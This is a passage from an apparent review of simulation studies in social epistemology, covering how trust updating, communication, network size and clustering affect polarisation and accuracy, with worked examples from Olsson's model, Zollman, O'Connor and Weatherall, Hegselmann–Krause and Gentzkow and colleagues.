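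The argument for putting the isolated fixed-trust agent first is sound. With fixed trust, only the surplus of correct reports over incorrect ones matters. If the reliability is 0.66, the surplus grows by about 32 for every 100 reports, which multiplies her odds by more than a billion. A reliability of 0.51 would also be enough, although the surplus would grow by only about 2 per 100 reports. Even after a long run of bad luck, the surplus must eventually grow without limit, so her credence must approach 1. Early mistakes can't mislead her permanently, because each correct report counts as much as the last.

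Roughly 99 per cent of such agents would lean towards the truth after about 500 steps, or 50 reports, but the simulation ran for only 50 steps.

The second place of the isolated updating agents is less certain. An early run of wrong reports can trap them in the spiral of distrust that Vallinder and Olsson describe. Some of them should therefore never reach the truth, which is a good reason to rank them below isolated agents with fixed trust. But von Sydow and colleagues don't show that fewer of them get trapped than communicating fixed-trust agents do, and only a longer simulation could settle this.

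### Is it worth being right sooner?

Which kind of agent did best depends on how one judges a rule for trusting others. *Testimonial Norms*, a study of such rules in scientific communities, judges them by whether they lead people to the truth, how quickly they do, and how often they lead to false beliefs when error is unavoidable. Agents who communicate and update their trust do well on speed, but badly on the other two criteria when the evidence is only moderately reliable.

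Speed sometimes matters most. Von Sydow and colleagues imagine that a tiger is in the forest. Someone who quickly becomes confident of this can retreat to safety, and would gain little from a method that makes everyone certain much later. But the example assumes that her group reaches the right answer. If the group got stuck on the wrong one, the faster method would make her confident that the forest was safe, and later warnings might only reassure her.

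The measure of accuracy also affects the comparison. The 2019 study tracked average credence in a true claim, which amounts to measuring error as the distance from 1. The 2018 study used squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Suppose everyone in one group has a credence of 0.8 in the truth, while in another group 80 per cent are certain of the truth and 20 per cent are certain of the falsehood. The average credence is 0.8 in both groups, but the average squared error is 0.04 in the first and 0.20 in the second. Von Sydow and colleagues acknowledge that squared error would make the early leaders look worse.

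Squared error is preferable here because plain distance rewards overconfidence. Under plain distance, someone who thinks a claim is 70 per cent likely has an expected error of 0.42, but could reduce it to 0.30 by pretending to be certain. With squared error, she does best by keeping her credence at 0.7. A quickly rising average is therefore not enough to show that the updaters are reasoning well.

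Von Sydow and colleagues raise a similar worry. If quick confidence is an advantage, a rule that makes agents even more confident than Olsson's does would seem better still. Quick confidence also makes things worse when the evidence is anti-reliable. They reply that most sources are probably right more often than wrong, so the updaters would still gain on average. They add that the agents started with a confidence of 0.5 in a true claim, so becoming more confident was an improvement, at least up to a point.

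They suggest comparing the agents with an ideal agent who receives everybody's evidence at once. They did not run this comparison, but we can estimate the result roughly. After 20 steps, the group has received about 100 pieces of evidence from the world. At a reliability of 0.66, about 66 of them are right, which would justify near-certainty in the truth. So the updaters who quickly became confident of the truth were no more confident than the group's evidence warranted, even if their own reasons were poor. The agents who became convinced of the falsehood were not justified by that evidence. The group had enough of it to correct them, but the agents were passing on only "true" or "false", and some had stopped trusting those who could have helped.

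The three researchers did not fully agree on how to interpret their results. After the poor results for single hearers, they presented the updaters' speed as a possible benefit, but added that it might instead be harmful. Their results make a stronger case against updating than for it when evidence is moderately reliable and there is time to wait. If a decision cannot wait, whether updating is better depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to be undecided.

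### When disagreement helps

Lasting disagreement hurts the group in these simulations, but philosophers of science have found that temporary disagreement can help. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one. They already know how well the old treatment works, so only tests of the new one can show which is better. Their credences that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each researcher works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one.

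Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests count slightly against it, with a likelihood ratio of 2/3 each. If the researchers share their results, their credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four then prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and they never discover their mistake. In Zollman's example, this has a 16 per cent chance of happening. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard her colleague's result, her credence would have been 0.56 and she would have kept testing.

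Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes, with 10,000 runs for each network. Groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but took longer. He found the same trade-off when he tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Sparse communication kept some researchers testing the unpopular treatment long enough for better evidence to arrive.

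Both models therefore involve a trade-off between speed and reliability, but disagreement plays a different part in each. The researchers in Zollman's model choose what to test based on their beliefs, so a dissenter can produce evidence that nobody else would have looked for. Zollman points out that this would not be true of passive observers. The agents in the 2019 study are passive in this sense. Evidence from the world reaches them at the same rate whatever they believe, so a dissenting camp adds no new evidence.

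The disagreement in Zollman's model also has to end for the group to benefit. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes the same point about teams in general. It argues that many methods for improving a team's solutions work by maintaining a variety of solutions while the team moves towards a consensus. Agents who have learned to distrust each other may never reach a consensus. Even if a dissenting camp ran its own tests and found something important, the other camp would treat its reports as evidence for the opposite.

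## What communication, network size and network shape add

Whether a mistaken camp survives depends partly on who listens to whom. In a 2024 study, Hahn and colleagues separated this from the effect of updating trust by running Olsson's model with and without communication, with and without trust updating, and in networks of different sizes and shapes.

### Small-world networks

Two friends of the same person often know each other. *Clustering* measures how common this is in a network. For each person, you work out what share of the pairs among her neighbours (the people she is linked to) are linked to each other. Clustering is the average of these shares. In a small-world network, clustering is fairly high, but a few long-distance links keep the chains between any two members short. Facebook's network has these features.

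The usual way to build one starts with a ring in which each agent is linked to her nearest neighbors. The program then moves one end of each link to a random agent with a fixed *rewiring probability*. At a rewiring probability of 0 the ring stays as it was, and at 1 all the links are random.

In a ring of 90 agents with two neighbours on each side, clustering is 0.5, and news has to cross 23 links to reach the far side. Rewiring a few links at random shortens this route greatly but preserves most of the clustering. A triangle of linked agents survives only if none of its three links is rewired, so a rewiring probability of 0.2 preserves about 51 per cent of the original clustering, and 0.5 preserves about 13 per cent.

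Hahn and colleagues set the number of neighbours to two and the rewiring probability, in their main runs, to 0.2. "Two" presumably means two on each side. With only one on each side, no agent's neighbours would be linked to each other, and there would be no clustering to lose. (The 2019 study of beliefs over time used the same setting, so its agents probably had four neighbours rather than two.)

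### The 2024 experiment

The main runs used groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents and set the reliability of evidence from the world at 0.55, 0.66 or 0.75. For each combination, the researchers compared the same four kinds of agent as in the 2019 study. Agents in the larger networks had no more neighbours than agents in the smaller ones.

The researchers also used the same starting credences, trust and threshold for speaking, the same 10 per cent chance of receiving evidence at each step and the same 25 per cent chance of speaking. But the claim was true in only 60 per cent of runs. They ran each combination 100 times, for 50 steps each time.

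They measured polarisation in two main ways. The first counts a group as polarised if at least one agent ends with a credence above 0.999 and at least one ends below 0.001. Like the distance between the two most extreme opinions, this measure does not distinguish two camps from an even spread of credences. The second measure therefore sorts the final credences and takes the largest gap between neighbours. This gap is close to 1 if some agents are certain of one answer and the rest are certain of the other, but only about 0.03 if 30 agents are spread evenly.

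Neither measure shows the size of the smaller camp. A single dissenter among 90 agents can make the group count as polarised and produce a gap of nearly 1. The standard deviation, which Hahn and colleagues report in supplementary material, does reflect the smaller camp's size, and would be only about 0.1 for a group with one such dissenter.

### Two separate causes

No group of isolated agents with fixed trust polarised, but some groups of isolated agents that updated their trust did. Updating trust can therefore split a group even if its members never communicate. Communication increased polarisation among both kinds of agent, so it can also split a group whose members all trust every source equally.

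The difference between the two kinds of isolated agent is partly due to how many reports each needs. If all the reports agree, a fixed-trust agent needs eleven to pass 0.999. An updater needs only seven, because each report she expected makes the next one more persuasive. On average, an isolated agent receives five reports in a run. Nearly a quarter of agents receive seven or more, but fewer than one in a hundred receives eleven.

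Agents receive many more reports from each other than from the world. An agent that stays above the speaking threshold throughout a run sends each neighbour about twelve messages. Messages from one such neighbour are enough to raise an undecided fixed-trust agent's belief above 0.999, even if neither agent gets any new evidence. Hahn and colleagues describe this amplification as a kind of double counting.

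Fixed-trust agents split because chance gives them different evidence and different neighbours, though they never respond to the same report in opposite ways. Hahn and colleagues conclude that polarisation doesn't require people to weigh evidence differently, contrary to what both Olsson and Pallavicini and colleagues had supposed. It also doesn't require them to seek out sources that agree with them, since these agents have no control over what they hear.

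Groups polarised less when the evidence from the world was more reliable, because fewer agents started out misled. A fixed-trust agent starts to speak once she has received three more reports for one answer than for the other. If all her reports came from the world, the chance that she has picked the wrong answer is about 35 per cent at a reliability of 0.55, 12 per cent at 0.66 and 4 per cent at 0.75.

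In some conditions, communication and trust updating together also increased polarisation by more than the sum of their separate effects. This is to be expected, because agents can learn to distrust their neighbours only if they communicate with them. But the comparison may exaggerate the interaction. Isolated agents get so little evidence that few of them can reach 0.999 or 0.001 under either rule, so trust updating can have little measured effect without communication.

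Hahn and colleagues got the same broad pattern with other thresholds for speaking. In one set of runs, agents had a 20 per cent chance of receiving evidence at each step and a 50 per cent chance of speaking if they were sure enough, and in another set the researchers swapped these figures. More evidence and less talk made beliefs more accurate, and communication then improved accuracy at every group size. The effect on polarisation depended on the quality of the evidence and the kind of agent, but communicating groups and updaters still polarised more.

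### Do larger groups split more?

Polarisation among communicating agents increased with group size, while accuracy hardly changed. Hahn and colleagues confirmed this with groups of many sizes between 4 and 100. They consider it one of their most important results because it suggests that enlarging a network can divide people even if nothing else about them changes.

A simpler explanation is that a larger group has more members who might end up at each extreme, and the first measure requires only one at each. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall found a slight increase with size in a different model, with communities of 2 to 20 scientists who all shared their results. They attributed it to larger groups being more likely to contain at least one stable dissenter.

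Larger groups can be much more likely to contain extremists on both sides. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of becoming certain that a claim is true and a 1 per cent chance of becoming certain that it is false. About 7 per cent of groups of 30 would contain both kinds of extremist, compared with about 35 per cent of groups of 90.

Hahn and colleagues reply that their isolated fixed-trust agents did not polarise more in larger groups, so the increase must come from communication. But this control could hardly have shown an increase. To become certain, an isolated fixed-trust agent needs at least eleven more reports in one direction than in the other, and it receives only about five in total. Even at a reliability of 0.55, only about one in 600,000 of these agents would be expected to end up certain of the wrong answer. The control result would be zero for 30, 60 and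 90 agents whether or not chance explained the increase in the communicating groups.

The isolated updaters are a better test because they can reach the extremes. They do not influence each other, so any effect of group size on them must be due to chance. At a reliability of 0.55, counting only agents whose reports all agree, extremists should appear on both sides in at least 0.1 per cent of groups of 30 and at least 0.9 per cent of groups of 90. Both figures are small, but the second is about eight times the first.

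Chance should also affect the isolated fixed-trust agents once they have more evidence. In the runs with a 50 per cent chance of evidence at each step, they receive about 25 reports. At a reliability of 0.55, roughly 5 per cent of them should become certain of the truth and 0.5 per cent certain of the falsehood. Extremists on both sides would then appear in about 10 per cent of groups of 30 and about a third of groups of 90, without any communication or trust updating. So the finding that isolated fixed-trust agents don't polarise depends on how little evidence they had in the main runs. (With far more evidence the splits would disappear again, because all these agents would reach the truth.)

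The largest-gap measure gave the same main results as the first measure. This helps to answer the version of the chance explanation in which larger groups merely have more people scattered across the whole range of credences, because the extra people would shrink the largest gap. With credences scattered at random, that gap averages about 0.13 among 30 agents and 0.06 among 90. But the measure doesn't help against O'Connor and Weatherall's explanation. If almost everyone is near 1, a single dissenter near 0 creates a gap of nearly 1, and larger groups are more likely to contain such a dissenter.

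#### Joining small groups together

Agents who communicate do not form their beliefs independently, and those close together in the network tend to agree. Counting individuals therefore isn't quite the right way to estimate what would happen by chance. It may be better to treat a large network as several neighbourhoods, each of which can settle on its own answer.

Suppose every group of 30 reached agreement, on the truth 70 per cent of the time and on the falsehood 30 per cent of the time, so that no group was polarised. If we then counted every three groups as one group of 90, without adding any links between them, all three would agree in 37 per cent of cases. The other 63 per cent of the new groups would be polarised, although nobody's belief had changed.

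Random links carry messages across the group in the simulated networks, which are not cut into separate parts like this. But each agent keeps the same number of neighbours as the network grows, and a run lasts only 50 steps, so distant parts of a large network may well settle on different answers.

This would also explain why accuracy stayed the same. Joining groups on paper does not alter anyone's error, only whether disagreements fall within a group or between groups. Hahn (2023), in *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives*, uses an identity that makes the connection exact for squared error:

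error of the group's average belief = average error of its members − variance of their beliefs

If members of larger groups are individually no more accurate but their beliefs vary more, the group's average belief must be closer to the truth. On this reading, a larger group is divided more often, but its average belief is less often far from the truth.

One could test this by comparing connected networks of 90 agents with sets of three unconnected networks of 30. Any difference in polarisation would show the effect of the links between the parts, which might reduce polarisation. Hahn and colleagues are right that their fixed-trust agents needed communication to reach the extremes in the main runs, but their results don't show that joining a larger network makes any particular person more likely to become an extremist.

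### How clustering protects a minority

To study network shape, the researchers varied the rewiring probability from 0 to 1. At each setting, they ran every combination of 21 group sizes and 21 reliability levels 100 times.

Raising the rewiring probability tended to reduce polarisation among fixed-trust agents but made no real difference among updaters. Hahn and colleagues argue that a fixed-trust agent needs like-minded neighbours to keep a minority view, whereas an updater can keep one without them once she distrusts those who disagree with her.

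Suppose that 30 per cent of a group wrongly believe that a claim is false. In a ring where each agent has four neighbours, the minority may all sit together, so that those in the middle hear only from people who agree with them. If all the links are random, on average 1.2 of a minority member's four neighbours agree with her, and the chance that at least three do is only about 8 per cent.

Suppose two members of this minority each have a credence of 0.05 in the claim, and each repeatedly hears from one neighbour that it is true. The fixed-trust agent changes sides after five messages. The updater, if she still has her original Beta(2,1) trust in this neighbour, lowers that trust from 0.67 to 0.52 after the first message and to 0.43 after the second. By then her credence has risen only to 0.10, and the third message reduces it. Scattering the minority exposes both agents to more opposition,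 but only the fixed-trust agent is likely to be persuaded by it.

The explanation fits the results, though the researchers did not test it separately. Rewiring also shortens the chains between agents, which could help fixed-trust agents agree because majority opinion reaches every part of the network sooner. Separating the two effects would require changing clustering while keeping chain length the same.

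An earlier study with Olsson's model, *Truth tracking performance of social networks* (Hahn, Hansen and Olsson, 2020), also found that clustering can be harmful. It simulated groups of initially undecided agents on a wide range of networks and measured how well each group converged on the truth. Groups did worse when agents had more links and when those links were more clustered. These two features accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in performance between networks, and both made it more likely that all or part of a group would get stuck on a false opinion.

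This seems to conflict with the 2024 study, in which network shape had no meaningful effect on accuracy. But the 2024 study kept the number of neighbours fixed, whereas the earlier one varied it. The 96 per cent is also a share of the differences between networks, so it doesn't show how large they were.

The effect of extra links depends mostly on what people send along them. Angere and Olsson found that denser networks did worse because their members sent each other too many messages, but that density could help if people followed stricter norms about when to speak.

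Hahn points out that two people with the same evidence from the world and the same number of neighbours can differ in how accurate their beliefs become because they occupy different places in the network. Neither can see the effect of her position from her own conversations, since it depends on whom her neighbours listen to.

### Better-informed voters and worse majorities

Communication can make individuals more accurate while making their collective decisions worse. Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2018), in *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well*, showed this in simulations where agents voted on whether a claim was true.

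The study builds on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, 101 independent voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 84 per cent of the time.

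A modest amount of dependence can remove this advantage. Suppose that everyone in a large group, including an opinion leader, is right 60 per cent of the time when judging alone, but each of the others has a 20 per cent chance of copying the leader instead. If the leader is right, each of the others is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. If the leader is wrong, that probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just under half. The majority therefore almost always sides with the leader, and is right only about 60 per cent of the time however many more people vote.

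The simulated groups had 4 to 100 members and no official leader, but members influenced one another through the network. At each step, an agent had a 20 per cent chance of receiving evidence and, if she was sure enough, a 50 per cent chance of speaking. After 50 steps, each agent voted for the answer she thought more likely.

Communication made individual voters more accurate, but majority votes gained less from group size than they did among shadow agents. With evidence of reliability 0.55, even the largest communicating groups chose correctly almost 20 percentage points less often than the matching groups of shadow agents. Without communication, these groups would have been right almost every time, since an isolated fixed-trust agent with ten such reports should vote correctly about 62 per cent of the time, and a majority of 100 such agents about 99 per cent of the time.

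When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, so that agents received more evidence and talked less, both individuals and majorities became more accurate, and the majority gained more from group size. Updaters and fixed-trust agents got almost identical results, so the loss came from communication itself and had little to do with how agents judged their sources.

The voting results also show that polarisation doesn't reliably indicate whether a group has reached the wrong conclusion. A group split 60 to 40 in favour of the truth still votes correctly, while a group that unanimously accepts a falsehood votes incorrectly without being polarised.

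### What this implies about social media

Hahn and colleagues suggest that social media may have increased polarisation by enlarging people's communication networks. In most explanations, the cause is *echo chambers*, in which people hear mainly from those who agree with them. Evidence on how common these are is mixed and varies by platform, topic and user. In the simulations, agents polarise even though neither they nor an algorithm chooses whom they communicate with, so polarisation alone is not evidence of echo chambers or motivated reasoning.

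A model can show this much, because the claim is about what is possible. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015), by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, treats such models as sources of "how-potentially" stories, which direct attention to things that might happen in real communities. Such a story deserves further study if it survives changes to the model, or if there is good reason to think that its conditions hold in the real world. The effects of communication and trust updating survive changes within Olsson's model, but it is much less clear whether the conditions hold on social media.

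Size is the weakest part of the comparison. Hahn and colleagues think the trend up to 100 agents can be extrapolated to larger networks, but their first measure cannot keep rising. If only one person in a million became certain of each answer, a country of ten million would almost certainly contain both kinds of extremist and would count as fully polarised. The measure could not distinguish that country from one split into two equal camps, which is the kind of division that worries people about social media.

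It is also unclear whether social media enlarged the network in the relevant sense. Chains of acquaintances already connected most people in a country before the internet. Hahn and colleagues themselves cite evidence that Facebook has not changed how many close contacts people have, after accounting for demographic differences. They argue that it has instead changed the wider network around those contacts and how often people communicate.

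The results on the balance between evidence and talk may therefore be more relevant than those on size. They suggest that platforms could do harm by making it easier to repeat opinions than to gather evidence. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) finds that unlimited sharing can make beliefs less accurate even among agents who cooperate and process information perfectly, particularly when similar agents are linked to each other. Limiting sharing can improve accuracy. This makes it harder to attribute the earlier results to the crude way Olsson's agents count messages, though the study concerns accuracy rather than polarisation.

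Real platforms also differ from the simulated networks in ways that could strengthen or weaken these effects. In the small-world networks Hahn and colleagues used, everyone has a similar number of neighbours, whereas online a few people have millions of followers. Users can also give reasons, discuss many subjects and unfollow people they distrust, while the simulated agents can only say "true" or "false" about one claim and must keep listening to their neighbours.

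Linköping University's *Online echo chambers structurally favor the spreading of misinformation* reports an experiment on how a network's shape affects real people. Researchers placed American liberals and conservatives in online networks and tracked the messages they shared. In half of the networks, each person's contacts were evenly divided between the two sides, and in the other half, the contacts shared that person's politics. The segregated networks favoured the spread of misinformation. This supports the general idea that structure matters, but people may share a message without believing it. A test of the mechanism in Olsson's model would also have to measure participants' credences and their trust in one another as the messages arrived.

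## Other models in which distrust divides a group

Most of the simulations described so far use Olsson's rule for revising trust, so their results could depend on that rule. In his model, agents exchange bare opinions, can count the same evidence many times, and may come to believe the opposite of what a source tells them. Other researchers have built models without some or all of these features, and the groups in those models often divide too.

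### Scientists who discount each other's results

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall model researchers who share their data honestly but trust a colleague's data less the more they disagree with her. They motivate the model with a decades-long dispute among doctors about Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Some doctors think the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that longer courses help, while most think symptoms that remain after treatment have other causes. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each dismisses the other's evidence.

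The model adapts Zollman's example of two medical treatments, in which scientists test the new one only if they think it is better. The old treatment works half the time. The new one could work slightly more or slightly less often than that, and in fact it works slightly more often. Each scientist who tests it treats a fixed number of patients and reports the results to everyone.

Each scientist takes her own results at face value but treats a colleague's report as uncertain. She updates by Jeffrey's rule, which extends Bayes' rule to evidence that may not have occurred. If H is the claim that the new treatment is better and E is the reported result, the rule is:

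new credence = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not-E) × (1 − q)

Here q is her probability that the result really occurred. In the first version of the model, it is:

q = 1 − min(1, M × d) × (1 − P(E))

The distance d is the difference between the two scientists' credences, and P(E) is the probability she gave to this result beforehand. M is the *mistrust multiplier*, which determines how quickly trust falls with distance. Substituting q into Jeffrey's rule and cancelling terms gives a much simpler formula, which holds as long as M × d is no more than 1:

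change in credence = (1 − M × d) × change under full trust

If two scientists agree exactly, each updates on the other's evidence by the full amount Bayes' rule requires. They update less as the distance d between their beliefs grows, and they ignore each other's evidence once M × d reaches 1.

In an example from the paper, a scientist with a credence of 0.6 tests the new treatment on ten patients. Seven recover, which raises her credence to 0.88. A colleague with a credence of 0.3 would move to 0.68 if she fully trusted the report. But her credence was 0.3 below the scientist's before the test, and with the multiplier of 2 that the paper's figures imply, she makes only 40 per cent of this change and ends at 0.45.

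A third scientist, a sceptic, starts at 0.2. She makes only 20 per cent of the full change and ends at 0.27. All three have moved towards the truth, but the gap between the optimist and the sceptic has grown from 0.4 to 0.61. With a multiplier of 2, scientists ignore anyone whose belief is at least 0.5 away from their own, so the sceptic will learn nothing more from the optimist unless the optimist loses confidence.

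The second version allows reversal:

q = max(1 − M × d × (1 − P(E)), 0)

Now 1 − M × d can be negative. If the optimist next reports six recoveries in ten patients, the sceptic stays at 0.27 in the first version but falls to 0.24 in the second. Full trust would have raised her to 0.46. This reversal is fairly weak because q can't fall below zero. At worst, the sceptic concludes that the optimist did not get exactly six recoveries, which tells her little about the real result. In Olsson's model, a distrusted source's report can count against a claim as strongly as a trusted source's report counts for it.

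#### When the split lasts

Credences in the model never reach 0 or 1, so any two scientists' credences differ by less than 1. If the multiplier is 1 or less, every report therefore has some influence, and the group eventually agrees. A lasting split requires a multiplier above 1. At 1.1, for example, a scientist with a credence of 0.04 ignores one with a credence of 0.99.

O'Connor and Weatherall got similar results from other formulas, provided that influence disappeared or reversed at some distance. If influence shrinks with distance but never reaches zero, a split is only temporary, although it can last so long that it is practically permanent.

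They simulated groups of 2 to 20 scientists, with multipliers from 0 to 3, and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. Without reversal, 50 per cent of runs ended in polarisation, 40 per cent in agreement on the better treatment and 10 per cent in agreement on the worse one. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the percentages depend on the settings chosen. But a higher multiplier made splits more common and put more of the group on the wrong side. Reversal also made splits slightly more common, and it pushed the mistaken scientists' credences below 0.01, whereas without it they stayed at various values below 0.5.

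Mistrust also slows groups that do reach the truth. *Ignorance in Social Networks*, from the PolyGraphs project, reports results from a separate Python version of the model with the multiplier set to 1. In one set of runs with 16 scientists, groups that reached the right answer took 3,233 steps on average, compared with 1,287 under full trust. With 64 scientists, the averages were 1,575 and 419.

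These splits can't come from double counting, which Assaad and Hahn think distorts the results of Olsson's model. Every test produces new data, and the scientist who ran it reports directly to all the others. This also means the splits can't come from scientists seeing different evidence.

However, unlike in Olsson's model, the split depends on scientists who prefer the old treatment no longer testing the new one. Their only evidence about the new treatment then comes from people they distrust. If they occasionally tested it themselves, they would fully trust their results, and in the version without reversal they would eventually discover that it works better.

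### How unrelated beliefs become linked

People who disagree about one subject often disagree about others. In the United States, for example, people who reject climate science also tend to think widespread gun ownership carries few risks. A shared ideology or personality type might explain this. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) show that mistrust could produce the same pattern without either.

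Their scientists investigate two unrelated questions at once, and trust depends on how far apart they are on both:

d = √[(difference on question 1)² + (difference on question 2)²]

Suppose one person has a credence of 0.7 that a vaccine is safe and 0.9 that genetically modified crops are safe, while another has credences of 0.6 and 0.1. The distance between their beliefs is 0.81, almost entirely because they disagree about the crops. With a multiplier of 1.25, each ignores everything the other reports, even about the vaccine. If their trust depended only on their views about the vaccine, each would make 88 per cent of the full change.

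In the first simulations, half the group was certain that a claim was true and the other half was certain it was false. Credences on a second question started at random. When the group split on the second question too, the new split tended to follow the old one. Which camp ended up with which belief varied from run to run, since nothing connected the two questions except trust. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the fixed belief could also stand for something like political party or race.

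Beliefs also became linked when opinions on both questions started at random. For comparison, the researchers reran the model with trust on each question depending only on agreement about that question. The correlation between beliefs was always higher when trust depended on agreement about both. It was strongest at moderate levels of mistrust. At very high levels, people trusted only those who agreed with them on both questions, so the group split into four factions, one for each combination of beliefs. This made it harder to predict a person's view on one question from her view on the other, even though the group was more divided.

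Adding questions makes division easier because people's beliefs can be further apart. The greatest possible distance is 1.41 with two questions and 1.73 with three. With two questions, a lasting split becomes possible once the multiplier exceeds about 0.71. This effect depends on how people combine their disagreements across questions. Weatherall and O'Connor note that if people based their trust on whichever belief they shared most closely, discussing more subjects could help them learn from each other.

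#### A replication in Python

Zack Davis's *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* (2020) describes his own version of the model, which he wrote because the paper did not seem to include its code. In a run with 200 agents, three questions and a multiplier of 2, some agents reached the truth on all three, while others formed factions that were each wrong about at least one.

Davis's rule is equivalent to the version without reversal. He left out the prior probability of the evidence, believing that this simplified the original rule, but that probability cancels out, as the simpler formula above shows. He therefore replicated the model more closely than he thought. However, he did not report how often factions formed, or compare the correlation between beliefs with the level expected by chance.

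Weatherall and O'Connor call the agents' rule defensible for an individual but harmful when a whole community uses it. Davis instead blames the agents' assumption that people who disagree with them produce misleading data, which is false in this model. One of his readers also pointed out that the agents reach different conclusions if the same reports arrive in a different order. Step-by-step updating in Olsson's model has the same defect.

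### Ignoring anyone too far away

Camps can form even in models with no evidence and no reversal. *Scientific Polarization* describes an influential example, the *bounded confidence* model that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, they replace it with the average of the opinions within a certain distance of their own and ignore the rest.

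Suppose six people have opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If they listen to anyone within 0.25 of their own opinion, the first three move to 0.2 and the last three to 0.8 after one round, and they stay there. If they listen to anyone within 0.45, the people at 0.3 and 0.7 listen to each other and draw the two sides together, and after four rounds everyone is at 0.5.

This model can produce camps only if people start with different opinions, because if everyone begins at 0.5, every average is also 0.5. O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists need initial differences too. If they all started with the same credence, they would trust each other completely, receive the same data and never disagree. The agents in Hahn and colleagues' 2024 simulations, however, all started at 0.5 with the same trust in every source and still came to disagree through chance alone.

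The original bounded confidence model also has no right answer. Hegselmann and Krause added one in 2006 and made some or all of the agents move towards it as well as towards each other's opinions. If every agent was pulled even slightly towards the truth, they all reached it. A lasting split required some agents to respond only to others' opinions. O'Connor and Weatherall's sceptics end up in a similar position when they stop testing the new treatment, because only other agents' reports could then change their minds.

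#### One pass through a network

Agents in these models interact repeatedly, but like-minded clusters can form even if information passes through a network only once. In simulations with 1,000 agents, each linked to her nearest neighbours, one agent declared for or against a claim at random. Her neighbours revised their credences and permanently chose a side. Some of them announced their choice to their own neighbours, who then went through the same steps.

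In one condition, hearers found a speaker more credible if more of their own neighbours agreed with what the speaker said. In the other, they assigned credibility at random. The population divided about equally between the two sides in both conditions, but like-minded neighbourhoods formed only in the first.

The average effect was small. Across 900 combinations of settings, 51.5 per cent of an agent's neighbours shared her view in the first condition and 49.8 per cent in the second. Clustering was stronger in sparse networks and disappeared once each agent was linked to about 15 to 20 per cent of the population. The hearers relied on their neighbours' opinions rather than their own, so these results don't show what a single pass would do under belief-based trust updating.

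### A small bias in one's own judgement

People can also come to trust the wrong sources if they overestimate their own impartiality. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model people who follow the news on many separate issues. On each issue, a person has some independent idea of the answer from her own reasoning or experience, which for global warming might include the weather where she lives. She never learns the right answers, so she judges a source by how closely its reports match her own conclusions over time. She knows that her reasoning may be inaccurate, but she assumes that it doesn't favour either political side, when in fact it slightly favours one.

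In this model, accuracy is a correlation with the truth rather than a probability of being right. Bias is a correlation with the conservative position, so a liberal bias is negative. The correlation between a person's conclusions and a source's reports is then:

own accuracy × source's accuracy + own bias × source's bias

Because she thinks her own bias is zero, she ignores the second term and attributes the whole correlation to accuracy. She divides it by her own accuracy, which in the simplest case she knows, to estimate the source's accuracy. This estimate is her trust in the source:

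trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / own accuracy

Suppose a person's own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a conservative bias of 0.1. She correctly assigns a trust of 0.6 to a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6. But she assigns a trust of 0.7 to a conservative source with an accuracy of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6, so she prefers it to the more accurate neutral source. She assigns only 0.1 to a liberal source with the same accuracy and an equally strong bias. If her own accuracy were 0.5, her trust in the conservative source would be 0.52 and she would choose the neutral one.

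A small bias matters most for people whose own judgement is poor, because they expect even an excellent source to agree with them only slightly more often than chance. A little extra agreement therefore looks to them like strong evidence that the source is accurate. An unbiased person eventually learns how accurate each source is, no matter how poor her reasoning, because her random errors cancel out over many issues. In Olsson's model, by contrast, an unlucky run of reports about one claim can mislead an unbiased person permanently.

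This way of judging sources falls between the belief-based and outcome-based methods. A person compares each report with a fresh conclusion of her own, rather than with a credence the same source may already have influenced. But she is still using her conclusion as a substitute for the real outcome.

Gentzkow and colleagues show that the bias has a large effect only if people must learn whom to trust. If they knew in advance how accurate a source was, they would rely on it whatever their own bias. The effect also requires biased sources. If all the sources are neutral, both sides choose the most accurate one and end up agreeing. If some are biased, seeing the full range of sources can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on what the sources are.

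### Learning opinions and trust together

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the statistical physics of learning to derive a rule very similar to Olsson's. They begin with one learner and one teacher. The teacher answers yes-or-no questions, but noise flips some of the answers before they reach the learner, who has to estimate both the right answers and how often noise flips them. Their rule approximates exact Bayesian reasoning, and they describe it as optimal for this situation when issues have many dimensions.

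The model represents each issue as a list of 30 numbers. An agent multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. One conversation can change many of her weights, and therefore her answers on other issues. She also keeps a separate estimate of how much to trust every other agent.

The model's equations resemble Olsson's, most clearly in his notation, where p is the hearer's credence in the message, m is her mean trust in the speaker and Z is the probability she gave to hearing the message. Her opinion shifts towards the message by (2m − 1)/Z times a positive number, and her trust shifts by (2p − 1)/Z times another positive number. As in Olsson's model, she therefore moves away from what a distrusted speaker says, and trusts a speaker more for agreeing with her. When a trusted speaker surprises her, she mainly revises her opinion or her trust,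 whichever she is less sure of.

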